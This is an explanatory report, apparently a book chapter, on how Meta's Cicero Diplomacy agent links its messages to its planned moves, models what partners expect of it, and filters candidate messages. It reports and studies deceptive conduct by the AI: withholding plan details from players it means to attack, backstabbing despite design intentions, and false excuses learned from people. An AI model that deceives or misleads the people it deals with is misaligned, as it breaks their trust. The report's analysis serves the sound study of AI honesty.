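| Take an army by sea to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance of taking Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
| Take an army by sea to Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia objects to an English army in Norway |
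| Take an army by sea to Norway and support France into Belgium, to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks the same question about Norway |

The messages to France show the effect most clearly. England asks France for support into Belgium when the plan is to take Belgium itself, and offers support when the plan is for France to take it. The position and earlier conversations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the plan, apart from some randomness in the model's word choice.

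A message can be consistent with a plan while revealing very little of it. Under the second plan, England is about to move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about the move but asks Russia only about Norway. England asks Russia exactly the same question under the third plan, which does not include that move. Under the first plan, England asks France for help while telling Germany that France is going to fall. All of these messages are consistent with England's orders.

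### How well the messages fitted the plans

Two expert Diplomacy players compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 positions from human games. The first version received only the conversation, the second also received the game state, and the third, which Cicero used, received the intent as well. The experts judged whether each message was consistent with the position and with the plan for the next moves, and whether it was notably good by the standard of an average human player.

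| What the model read | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | Notably good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

In the first version, 30 of the 126 messages did not fit the plan, compared with 21 in the second and 9 in the third. The first version had no information about the plan, but 76% of its messages still fit it, partly because a message such as "What's the plan for Bel?" is consistent with almost any set of orders.

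The experts were members of the Cicero team. They did not know which version had written each message, but they had chosen the positions themselves because they found them interesting, so the results may not represent an ordinary turn. The results also reflect the dialogue model alone, since the team had not yet applied the filters that removed bad messages during games.

The intents also helped the dialogue model predict what people had written. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the real text a higher probability. Adding the game state lowered it from 8.02 to 7.94, and adding intents as well lowered it to 7.70. Some improvement was expected, because the labelling model had read each message before labelling its intent. The result confirms that the dialogue model used the intents, but the ratings are stronger evidence that the intents improved the messages.

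Neither result shows that intents helped Cicero win games against people. Dinan said in the Reddit session that the team had not tried a version without intents on human players, because it would probably have frustrated them and been recognizable as an AI.

### Why the designers used the real plan, and what it cost

Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on the orders it actually planned to make, rather than on a separate, more attractive set. They chose the real plan because it made Cicero as honest as possible and best able to coordinate, since a partner's support is wasted if Cicero makes a different move from the one it announced.

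Using one plan also made Cicero's words less likely to contradict its moves, but it did not prevent Cicero from contradicting itself over time. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) mentions a game in which Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy replied that it had been Cicero's idea. Each run of the planner produced a new intent, with no record of earlier ones. A change in the recipient's half of the intent could therefore cause this kind of reversal, although the published example does not establish this as the cause.

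Honesty also had a strategic purpose. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later. Cicero's designers took this into account when they decided that its messages should match its plans, so Cicero did not have to work it out itself.

The main drawback was that Cicero could reveal an attack to its victim. If the intent included an attack on Germany, a message to Germany might mention it. Such intents were also rare in the dialogue model's training data, because the labels were based on what people had said, and people rarely tell someone they are about to attack them.

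Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player on the team, thought the leaks did little harm. He said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero gave away more attacks as it became more truthful, but still performed better. In his view, players who admit to an attack are more believable when they later say they will not attack. He gave no figures, and the team was concerned enough about leaks to build a filter against them. Zijlstra recalls that Cicero sometimes sent a player no message after choosing a move the player would dislike, because the filters had rejected every honest candidate message.

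The plan had little influence on whether Cicero tried to write to someone. A separate model made most of those decisions from the conversation and the position, without using the intent. But the team added a rule that Cicero should try to write to a player if its first plan of the turn involved supporting that player, receiving support from them, or attacking a common enemy. After the first two game years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

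Intents also covered only moves, so they gave Cicero no direct control over the reasons or excuses in its messages. Zijlstra remembers that after an unwelcome move, Cicero would often apologise and say it had not seen the other player's message in time, an excuse whose truth did not depend on the orders in its intent. It had probably learned this from people who said the same thing after going silent.

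Cicero could also describe its plan accurately and then change it before the turn ended. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis as saying that the designers meant Cicero never to backstab intentionally. *AI Deception* (2023) argues that it deceived people despite those efforts.

### The kind of self-model this requires

The intent gave Cicero a representation of its own plan. It contained the moves Cicero was about to make, and the dialogue model took these as input, so a different plan led to different messages, as in the English example. This applies only to the current turn, because the later moves in an intent were predictions of human behaviour, not plans.

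The dialogue model's input represented Cicero much like any other player. It listed the sender's and recipient's planned orders in separate entries with the same notation. Only the labels "sender" and "recipient" distinguished them. The model had learned from human players of all seven countries, and it could have written the other player's message if someone had swapped the two roles throughout the input. The intent did not include an estimate of whether Germany believed Austria's promise or what Germany expected Austria to do.

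## What did Cicero assume other players expected of it?

When Meta announced Cicero, it wrote that the agent "also predicts what other players think the agent's policy will be". A *policy* is a probability distribution over the moves a player might make this turn. None of the neural networks that Brown and colleagues list in Cicero was specifically for predicting other players' beliefs. The planner produced these predictions while forecasting each player's moves, which it did by calculating how that player would respond to a likely policy for Cicero.

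### What people would do

The planner started from an imitation model trained on human games to predict the orders of all seven players. The model's inputs were the position, recent orders and conversations, and its prediction for each player was that player's *anchor policy*. If Germany had promised to leave Austria alone, Germany's anchor policy favoured peaceful orders to the extent that people who made such promises in the training games had kept them.

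Players cannot read each other's private messages, so the team trained the model to predict from one player's point of view at a time. As England, for example, it had to predict Austria's orders without seeing Austria's messages to Italy.

The planner considered only 35 sets of orders for each player. It took 30 candidates from the imitation model and 30 from a second model, trained by self-play, which could produce strong moves people rarely make. It then kept the 35 most likely under the anchor policy.

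False messages, like the one about Paris, easily mislead the imitation model. In one position where Cicero plays England, the model assigns a probability of about 94% to England moving an army by sea to Norway, the natural continuation of its opening. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium. If Russia writes "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", the model assigns 85% to Belgium, although England never agreed to anything.

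### What they would gain

Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, also takes into account what each player would gain from a move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it for games without dialogue. It treats each player as wanting a high score while staying close to the anchor policy. Formally, player $i$ tries to maximize

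$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is the player's anchor policy. The term $u_i$ is the player's expected final score, where 1 means all the points in the game. Cicero got these scores from a *value function*, a network that estimates each player's final score from the board position.

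The last term is the cost of departing from the anchor policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_{a} \pi_i(a) \ln \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the player's policy matches the anchor policy, and it grows as the player gives more probability to moves that are unlikely under the anchor policy. The *anchor strength*, $\lambda$ (lambda), sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

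The planner finds the players' policies by repeating a calculation. In round $t$, it gives each possible move $a_i$ a new probability:

$$\pi_i^{\Delta t}(a_i) \propto \tau_i(a_i)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

$Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)$ is the expected score of the move if the other players follow the policies predicted in the previous round. The symbol $\propto$ means that the planner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It then averages the new policies, $\pi^{\Delta t}$, into its running prediction for all the players:

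$$\pi^t = \frac{t-1}{t}\, \pi^{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\, \pi^{\Delta t}$$

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and has agreed with Germany that neither will attack across their border. The imitation model gives an 80% chance that Germany honours the deal and a 20% chance that it attacks. Honouring the deal is worth 0.10 to Germany, and attacking is worth 0.16. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one step of the calculation gives

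$$P(\text{attack}) = \frac{0.2\, e^{0.16/0.3}}{0.8\, e^{0.10/0.3} + 0.2\, e^{0.16/0.3}} \approx 0.23$$

With $\lambda = 0.03$, the same formula gives about 0.65. The anchor strength $\lambda$ is the gain in score that multiplies the odds of a move by $e$, or about 2.7. Germany's gain of 0.06 is a fifth of $\lambda$ when $\lambda = 0.3$, so it barely changes the prediction. When $\lambda = 0.03$, the gain is twice $\lambda$ and raises the odds of an attack more than sevenfold.

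The 65% is the best compromise for a Germany with $\lambda = 0.03$. It gives a $U$ of about 0.125, compared with about 0.112 if Germany either kept to its anchor policy or attacked for certain.

The exponential also makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown gave this as one of the ideas behind the algorithm. If the anchor policy made all moves equally likely, piKL would reduce to quantal response equilibrium, a standard economic model of imperfect players. The human data adds information about which moves people find natural.

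Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in Diplomacy without messages. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that model. With a weaker anchor to that model ($\lambda = 0.001$), it scored about 5% better than planning with no anchor and was about 6% better at predicting what people did.

Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted human moves slightly more accurately than imitation alone in chess and Go, but found no clear gain in Diplomacy. There, its accuracy was similar, but the players it predicted made fewer mistakes. Brown and colleagues slightly overstated these results when they later wrote that piKL models strong human players better than imitation alone in several games, including Diplomacy.

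### A partner who is also predicting Cicero

The value of an attack depends on what Austria does, though the example so far treats it as fixed. Suppose an attack is worth 0.16 to Germany if Austria leaves the border open, but only 0.06 if Austria guards it. Guarding the border is worth 0.10 to Austria whatever Germany does. Leaving it open is worth 0.14 if Germany honours the deal and 0.04 if Germany attacks. Because of the deal, Austria's anchor policy gives an 80% chance of leaving the border open and 20% of guarding it.

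The planner updates both countries' policies in every round. If $\lambda$ is 0.03 for both, the policies settle at a 46% chance that Germany attacks and a 23% chance that Austria guards the border.

The 23% is in effect the planner's estimate of what Germany expects from Austria. The estimate is for an Austria that has had this conversation with Germany and weighs its interests about as a person would. But Cicero does not have to play that way. With a 46% chance of attack, guarding the border is worth 0.10 and leaving it open is worth about 0.094, so Cicero guards it.

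If Germany knew that Austria had decided not to trust it, the predicted chance of an attack would fall to about 6%. The planner keeps its prediction at 46% because Germany does not know this and is acting as if Austria will probably trust it.

### Six types of player

A single anchor strength $\lambda$ cannot describe both a cautious beginner and an expert who takes every opportunity. Cicero therefore used a variant called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which Bakhtin and colleagues had developed for the no-press agent Diplodocus. In each round, DiL-piKL draws a random $\lambda$ for each player. Cicero drew from six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before.

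Brown and colleagues suggest reading each value as a *type* of player. Types with a high $\lambda$ follow human habit, and types with a low $\lambda$ go after the best score. The random draw then represents uncertainty about which type one is facing. For the simple version of the German example, with the border open, the six types behave very differently:

| Anchor strength | Predicted chance that Germany attacks |
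|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.096 | 32% |
| 0.031 | 64% |
| 0.010 | 99% |
| 0.003 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

Averaged over the six types, the probability that Germany attacks is about 70%. Three of the types attack almost regardless of what Germany has said, which limits how far conversation can lower the average. Even if Germany's messages led the imitation model to predict with 99% probability that it would honour the deal, the average would still be about 49%. When a partner would gain this much from a betrayal, the planner gives it a substantial probability however friendly the partner's messages are.

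Cicero also multiplied the six values by a factor that was typically about 1 at the start of the game and grew with the uncertainty of a player's score over the coming turn. Where scores varied twice as much, the factor was about 2, which would lower the average in the example from 70% to 62%. The team had noticed informally that people seem to care less about a given gain when the outcome is more uncertain. On the first turn, Cicero multiplied all the values by a further ten so that it would expect, and play, the variety of openings that people do.

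These types differ in how readily they depart from habit, not in honesty. A low-$\lambda$ player will keep a promise whenever keeping it gives the best score. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) similarly used different values of $\lambda$ to model people of different skill levels.

Cicero's planner also never learned which type each player was, because it did no Bayesian updating of the kind shown in the earlier example of faithful and opportunist players. It gave the six values equal weight for every player on every turn, so it assigned a Germany that had attacked three times the same probability of being a score-chaser as one that had kept every promise. A player's past conduct could affect the prediction only through the anchor policy, which came from an imitation model that took earlier orders and messages as input.

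### Cicero as one of the types

During these calculations, Cicero drew its own $\lambda$ from the same six values, even though it knew how it would choose its move. Brown and colleagues explain that the draw "models the fact the other players are unaware of the agent's true type". When Cicero chose its move, it used $\lambda = 0.003$, near the end of the range that favors score over habit. But the partner it predicted was responding to a Cicero that might equally have played by habit.

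Diplodocus had already used the same approach. It modelled every player, including itself, as drawn from four types, and played as the type with the lowest $\lambda$. In the no-press paper, Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with BRBot, an agent trained to respond as well as possible to players who follow the imitation model. Against a varied pool of programs, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29% of the points, and BRBot averaged 18%. In the tournament with people, the two versions averaged 27% and 26% and BRBot averaged 23%, a difference too small to be conclusive over 50 games each.

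This is good evidence that assuming other players pursue their own interests helps, at least against programs. It does not show how much the assumption about the agent's own type contributed, because BRBot and Diplodocus differed in both assumptions.

### Who has read which messages

Diplodocus could predict all seven players' moves in one calculation because everyone has the same information in no-press Diplomacy. This approach doesn't work when players can send private messages. Brown and colleagues give the example of an agent playing Italy that discusses a move to Venice with Austria. If a single calculation used all of the agent's conversations, it would predict France's moves as if France had been told about the plan.

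Cicero avoided this by planning in pairs, running a separate 256-round calculation for each of the other six players. To predict France's moves, it computed anchor policies for France and for itself from the board, the recent orders, and the messages the two had exchanged, leaving out anything it had said to Austria. In each round, the model trained by self-play filled in likely moves for the other five players, given what France and Cicero were doing.

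As a result, Cicero had six predictions of its own moves, one for each other player. When it played Italy, the prediction it used with Austria would probably include the move the two had discussed, while the one it used with France included whatever move seemed natural from the Italian–French conversation. But Cicero's intents contained its real orders, whoever the recipient was.

This was a reasonable way to represent secrets, but it assumed that people kept them. Diplomacy players often pass on what they have heard. If Austria showed France the Italian plan, Cicero's calculation for France would not change unless France mentioned the plan to Cicero.

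The method also assumed that the conversation would lead France to expect what Cicero's imitation model predicted. If Cicero wrote "I might go west this year," France could take it as a threat even though most people would take it as small talk. The planner would then use a wrong estimate of what France expected.

### Agreements that Cicero could not see

Planning in pairs also failed to account for private agreements among the other players. For example, Germany might have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero has no information about which, so its separate predictions might give each country an even chance of choosing either place. If it combined those predictions as though they were independent, Germany would be predicted to support the wrong move half the time, although real partners would usually choose the same place.

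To correct for this, Cicero sampled 1,000 combinations of moves for the other six players from its separate predictions and weighted each one. The weight was the probability the self-play model gave the whole combination, divided by the probability it would have if the players acted independently. Suppose that model gives 45% to each of the two matching combinations and 5% to each of the two mismatched ones. Independent choices would give each of the four 25%, so a matching combination counts 1.8 times and a mismatched one 0.2 times. The predicted chance of a mismatch then falls from 50% to 10%.

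The self-play model had learned these patterns without any messages. Simulating conversations during training would have been too expensive, so the team used the fact that human orders already show the effects of human conversations. It developed another variant, CoShar piKL (for "correlated and shared"), in which all the players share one anchor policy over complete combinations of moves:

$$\pi^{\Delta t}(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

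Here $a$ is a set of orders for every player, and $\tau(a)$ is how likely people are to give that whole set. A supported attack that needs two countries to agree can therefore be likely even if each country's part would make no sense alone. Seven players with 35 options each can combine them in more than ten billion ways, so in training the team used an approximation that improved the policy in small steps.

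Simulations suggest that this worked. Brown and colleagues gave one agent different value functions and seated it with six imitation agents that coordinated their moves. It averaged 55% of the points with the value function trained in this way and 47% with one trained by the Diplodocus method. Against programs that chose their moves independently, it averaged 22% with the first and 26% with the second, so expecting private deals helped only when the other players made them.

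### How Cicero chose its own move

With a combined prediction for the other players, $\pi_{-i}$, Cicero chose the move that gave the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \ln \tau_i(a_i)$$

where $\lambda = 0.003$ and $\tau_i$ is its own anchor policy, which depends on its conversations. The second term is a small bonus for moves that fit the dialogue. A move that is ten times as likely under the anchor policy gets an advantage of $0.003 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.007, which is 0.7% of the points in the game. The bonus therefore decides between moves of similar value, but rarely does more than that.

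If Cicero were in Germany's position in the original example, with an 80% anchor on honouring the deal, the bonus for keeping it would be about 0.004. Attacking would gain 0.06, so Cicero would attack. It expected many of its partners to let what they had said guide their moves, but its own words had much less influence on its choice.

Bakhtin and colleagues say the difference was deliberate. The higher values of $\lambda$ let the dialogue inform Cicero's expectations of other players, and the lower value left Cicero free to depart from the usual human move when that move was poor.

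The same rule protects Cicero from the false thanks about Belgium. After Russia's message, the imitation model gives Belgium a probability of 85%. If the other 15% is all on Norway, the bonus favors Belgium by $0.003 \times \ln(85/15)$, or about 0.005. Cicero will still go to Norway if Norway is worth at least half a percentage point more.

Brown and colleagues wrote that the planning process "eliminates this weakness", which is true when the proposed move is clearly bad. A false message could still change the choice between two moves of nearly equal value.

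Russia's message could also distort what Cicero thinks Russia expects. Russia knows there was no agreement, but the message makes Belgium more likely in England's anchor policy for the pair. Cicero therefore predicts Russia's response to an England that is more likely to go to Belgium. This prediction may be roughly right, since Russia presumably hopes the trick has worked. But the planner would make the same adjustment if Russia were honestly confused, because Cicero did not separately predict whether a message was a lie. It relied on the anchor policy and the sender's interests to produce the right forecast.

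### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a position in which Cicero plays France. France and England would both do better if they stopped fighting, and Cicero has just proposed that they do. The paper shows what Cicero does after each of three possible replies.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel as long as the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero sends its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

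If England replies that it cannot trust France after fighting it all game, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack. It keeps its armies on the coast to defend and uses its fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the last reply, England tries to take advantage of Cicero by offering to leave the Channel if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero sends its fleet back to the North Atlantic but keeps the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable. Its planner rejects the part of the proposal with a low expected score, whereas an agent that only imitated people might well have accepted all of it.

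In the hostile reply, England says it distrusts France because of France's own behaviour. A human player might conclude that they had a bad reputation with England and look for a way to repair it. In Cicero's planner, the complaint changed the anchor policies, which changed the forecast of England's orders, and Cicero prepared for an attack. It had no separate estimate of England's trust that a later friendly act could raise.

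### How far this goes towards a self-model

Cicero's pairwise planning gave it a partner-expectation model, the second of the four grades, so Meta was justified in writing on its project page that Cicero predicted what moves the other players thought it would make.

The planner computed the predicted versions of Cicero to forecast a partner's behaviour, and did not use them in Cicero's final choice of move. It replaced these predictions each turn and as it planned again during a conversation. If France had expected an attack in the spring and none came, Cicero kept no record that France's expectation had been wrong. In the autumn, the imitation model still received the spring orders and messages, as far as they fitted into its input, but it had to infer their significance again.

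The predictions also concerned moves, not character. "Germany expects Austria to leave the border open" describes one set of orders on one turn. Germany might expect this because it trusts Austria or because it thinks Austria has no better option, and the prediction does not distinguish the two. Germany's reason might affect how it reacts when Austria makes a promise that would hurt Austria's own position to keep. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn and did not model how dialogue might affect relationships over the game.

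The planner also contained nothing specific to Cicero. The same imitation model supplied the anchor policy for Cicero and for its partner, and both drew from the same six types. Cicero therefore assumed that other players expected it to play like an ordinary, fairly strong human in its position. That was probably about right in the league, because its opponents believed they were playing a human.

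This assumption would have been worse if the other players had known about Cicero. Players who had read that its messages were based on its real plans might have trusted it more than a stranger. The planner could not have represented that extra trust unless it showed in their messages or moves.

The published tests do not show how accurately Cicero judged what other players expected of it. They measure how well piKL predicts moves and how many points its agents score. Either result could be good even if Cicero misjudged those expectations, since Germany's attack might be easy to predict from the board, whatever Germany expected Austria to do. To test this directly, researchers could ask players, before the orders were revealed, what they thought Cicero was about to do, and compare their answers with the planner's predictions.

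## Did Cicero weigh how a message would change a partner's expectations?

Cicero's planner predicted what a partner expected Cicero to do, and used that prediction to choose a move. Two of Cicero's message filters used similar predictions to choose what it said, and they came closer than any other part of Cicero to modelling how a partner saw it. One estimated whether a candidate message would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, and the other estimated how the message would change the recipient's moves. Brown and colleagues wrote that these filters choose messages that will "reinforce the partner's perception that the agent will take its intended action" and influence the partner's policy in Cicero's favour.

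The designers also worried that a nonsensical message might lose Cicero an ally. They trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from faulty ones, such as messages with one place name swapped for another. Cicero discarded a candidate if any classifier rated it too likely to be nonsense, which removed 53% of candidates in the league. The classifiers detected faults in the text but did not estimate how an ally would react to them.

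### Checking a message against the plan

The dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the intent it was given. A filter called *intent correspondence* checked for this using a model that predicts players' orders from the board and their conversations. It estimated the probability of Cicero's planned orders for the turn, with and without the candidate message. If the message lowered that probability by more than half a percentage point, Cicero discarded it.

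Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and plans to support Germany's attack on Silesia. Before the message, the model gives Austria's planned orders a probability of 30%. "I'll back you into Silesia" might raise this to 55%, "How are things with France?" might leave it at 30%, and "I think Bohemia should stay put" might lower it to 8%. Cicero would discard only the remark about Bohemia, because the filter removed messages that undermined the plan and did not rank the rest. The question about France would pass even though it does nothing to reinforce Germany's perception of the plan, so Brown and colleagues' description slightly overstates what the filter did.

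Contradictions were rare, which made the filter hard to test. Annotators found that only 20 of 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people contradicted their intents. The filter removed 13 of these (65%) and about 240 of the other messages (24%), so about 19 in 20 of the messages it removed were consistent with their intents. Contradictions fell from 2.0% of all messages to about 0.9% of those that remained.

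The 65% detection rate comes from only 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The 65% is also probably somewhat optimistic, because Bakhtin and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 1,013 messages they call a test set.

The false alarms may have done little harm. A Diplomacy expert read the messages from five games that Cicero played against itself and judged that most of the discarded ones did not clearly contradict the plan. But the expert described the bad material the filter removed as poor dialogue or "generic waffle", and thought the conversations were better without it. The expert also found no case where the filter blocked a contradiction that would have helped Cicero. In the league, the filter removed 18.78% of the messages the dialogue model generated.

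The fixed threshold seems to let through some messages that contradict the planned orders. The model estimates a single probability for the orders to all of a player's units together, so an unusual plan can have a very low probability from the start. If the model gives a surprise attack on Germany a probability of 0.3%, even a flat promise of peace cannot lower it by half a percentage point, so the filter would not stop the promise. The dialogue model should seldom write such a promise, though, because its intent contains the attack.

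### Can a prediction model stand in for a listener?

The model that forecast Cicero's orders learned from the orders that people submitted in human games. The records of those games did not include what the recipients of messages had expected. Brown and colleagues nevertheless call the model's forecast "the partner's perception," as if it were the partner's belief about Cicero's orders.

The substitution is reasonable if people trust messages about as much as the records justify. Suppose players who promise support in a certain position give it 80% of the time. The model will learn to predict support with about 80% probability. A newcomer might be almost certain of getting it, while someone who has just lost a game to a liar might put the chance at 30%. Some of this error doesn't affect the filter, since it depends only on how the estimate changes. For example, the message "I think Bohemia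 should stay put" would make both the newcomer and the sceptic expect less support.

The model's estimate can move in the wrong direction. False thanks, like Russia's message to England about Belgium, can make an imitation model predict moves that nobody agreed to. In the SuperDataScience podcast interview *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023), Cicero team member Alexander Miller described this as a way for opponents to exploit a negotiating program. The same pattern could mislead a filter that checks Cicero's own messages.

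Suppose Cicero, playing England, plans to enter Belgium and writes to France, "Thanks for agreeing to support me into Belgium!" when France has agreed to nothing. The prediction model would probably rate the move into Belgium as more likely, so the message would pass. France might well expect the move too, but it would also wonder why England had invented an agreement, and the probability of England's orders does not capture that suspicion.

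The model may also have had information that the recipient lacked. Brown and colleagues do not specify whether its input was limited to Cicero's conversation with the recipient. If the input also included the conversation in which Cicero and Russia had agreed on an attack, the model's estimate drew on private messages that the recipient had not seen.

Later games give some evidence of what listeners thought. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero and marked each message they received as true or a lie. People marked 14.4% of the 6,960 messages from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of the 2,276 messages from each other, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. The players knew in advance that a computer was playing, and they became fairly good at identifying it.

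A model trained on games between people has no information about how much a player distrusts machines, unless the player's messages reveal it. In these games, a message could therefore raise the model's estimate of how likely Cicero's plan was, while the person reading it took it for a lie. This was probably less of a problem in the league, where Cicero's opponents thought they were playing a human. The researchers did not compare the players' marks with the filter's estimates, so nobody knows how often the two differed.

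### Scoring a message by what the recipient would do

The other filter, *value-based filtering*, dealt with messages that fitted the plan but would hurt Cicero if it sent them. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player should not honestly announce Rock. The filter scored each candidate message in three steps:

1. It added the message to the conversation and used the imitation model to recompute the anchor policy.
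2. It ran piKL for Cicero and the recipient, which gave a new prediction of the recipient's moves.
3. It calculated Cicero's expected final score if Cicero played its planned orders against those moves.

Suppose Cicero, as Austria, plans to attack Silesia itself and wants Germany's support. The plan is worth 0.25 with the support and 0.15 without it. One candidate message points out that Russia could no longer threaten Berlin from Silesia, and the planner predicts that Germany would then give support with a probability of 70%. Another announces the attack without offering Germany anything, and the predicted probability is 30%. The scores are

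$$0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.22$$

$$0.3 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.18$$

The filter compared eight candidates at a time and acted only if the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.007 or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team chose these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time and not when all eight messages were worth about the same. In the Silesia example, a difference of seven percentage points in the chance of German support is enough to meet the 0.007 threshold. The factor of 1.1 matters only when the lowest score is below 0.07, meaning Cicero is doing badly, because a tenth of any higher score is more than 0.007.

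When the filter acted, it dropped the three lowest-scoring of eight messages, and Cicero picked one of the other five at random. Even if the argument about Berlin scored highest, it had only a one-in-five chance of being sent. Always choosing the top message would have come much closer to "maximize value", which is how Meta AI describes the purpose of the filtering. Brown and colleagues wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

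To test the filter, human experts compared messages it had kept with messages it had dropped in 127 situations. When they preferred one message, they chose the kept one 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The test relied on the experts' judgment, so it did not measure whether recipients changed their moves as predicted.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured how often suggestions changed players' plans. The researchers recorded players' planned moves before each negotiation and counted a suggestion as successful if it led the recipient to make a move they had not planned. Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's suggestions to each other. Cicero might have done even worse without the filter, but nobody ran the games that way to find out. Meta's simulations included a version of Cicero without the nonsense filters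 and one without any filters, but none that lacked only value-based filtering or only intent correspondence.

### Messages that work only through beliefs

The team could have trained a single network to predict Cicero's final score directly from a message. That network would have learned that friendly messages go with good results, partly because friendliness wins help, but also because players who already have allies write friendly messages to them. It could not easily have separated these two causes, so it might have recommended friendly messages where they would achieve nothing.

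In value-based filtering, a message could change Cicero's score only by changing the anchor policy, which in turn changed the predicted moves. Brown and colleagues call this the assumption that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". Under this assumption, piKL can correct some of the imitation model's mistakes, as it did when Cicero chose its moves. For example, if Cicero asks Germany to leave Munich undefended for no reason, piKL lowers the predicted chance that Germany will do so.

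Brown and colleagues claim only that this partly solves the problem. The anchor policy still contains the misleading patterns, and some of the player types in the planner stay close to it even when that lowers their expected score.

A promise that is too good to be true is given as another case that piKL should catch. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) applies a similar idea to the messages a player receives, using Cicero's value function to warn people about suspiciously generous proposals. Llama 3, the general-purpose language model that helped interpret the messages, labeled almost half of the data deceptive, so it could not identify deception precisely by itself.

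### A recipient who does not know the plan

When the filter scored a message, it held Cicero's orders fixed at the real plan. It had the recipient respond to what the planner thought the recipient would expect Cicero to do after reading the message, not to the real plan.

This separation lets the filter detect a leak. Suppose Austria plans to attack Munich, which is worth 0.25 if Germany leaves Munich undefended and 0.15 if Germany defends it. After "I'm coming for Munich", the planner predicts an 80% chance that Germany defends, so the message scores 0.17. After "Good luck against France", the predicted chance is 20% and the score is 0.23. If the calculation assumed Germany knew the plan, Germany would probably defend Munich after either message. Both messages would then score close to 0.15, giving the filter no basis for choosing the discreet one.

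The filter therefore used two sets of orders for Austria, the real ones and the ones Germany would expect. The planner already distinguished between them when it chose moves. In the filter, Cicero also compared how different messages would change Germany's expectations, and used the comparison to decide what to say.

When Cicero planned an attack, its two filters tended to remove opposite kinds of messages. Intent correspondence removed messages that made the attack seem less likely, such as a false promise of peace, provided the attack's initial probability was high enough to fall by half a percentage point. Value-based filtering tended to remove messages that gave the victim a reason to defend. Messages that avoided the subject, like "Good luck against France", were the most likely to pass both.

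Noam Brown confirmed in the MetaAI_Official session on Reddit that Cicero "might strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it had chosen to attack, which some people would count as deception. The filters could produce this behaviour without Cicero separately deciding to keep a secret.

### The cost of lost trust

Both filters covered only the current turn. Intent correspondence checked messages against Cicero's orders for that turn, so a promise about the following spring could not contradict them. Value-based filtering predicted the recipient's moves for the same turn, then scored the resulting position with the value function.

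The value function took the board and recent orders as input, but not messages. It could have learned some of the harm an attack does to the attacker's prospects, because its training kept play close to human habits, which include retaliation. But if the board and recent orders were the same, it gave the same value whether or not Cicero's move had broken a promise.

As a result, the filter could give a higher score to a message that would hurt Cicero later. Suppose Cicero is playing Austria, and a plain request gives a 30% chance of German support, while promising to help Germany into Warsaw in the spring raises it to 70%. As before, the promise scores 0.22 and the request 0.18. But suppose Cicero will choose a different move in the spring, and losing Germany's trust will then reduce the promise's value by 0.05. That makes the promise worth 0.17, less than the request. The filter still scores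 the promise 0.04 higher, because its calculation includes neither the spring move nor Germany's reaction to it.

The same omission makes the filter undervalue candour. If Andrew Goff is right that admitting to an attack makes a player more believable later, an admission can be worth sending even when it lets the victim defend. The filter would penalise the admission for the stronger defence without accounting for the trust it earned.

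A promise that wins over Germany may also alarm Russia if Germany shares it. The filter, like the planner's pairwise predictions, treated the conversation as private.

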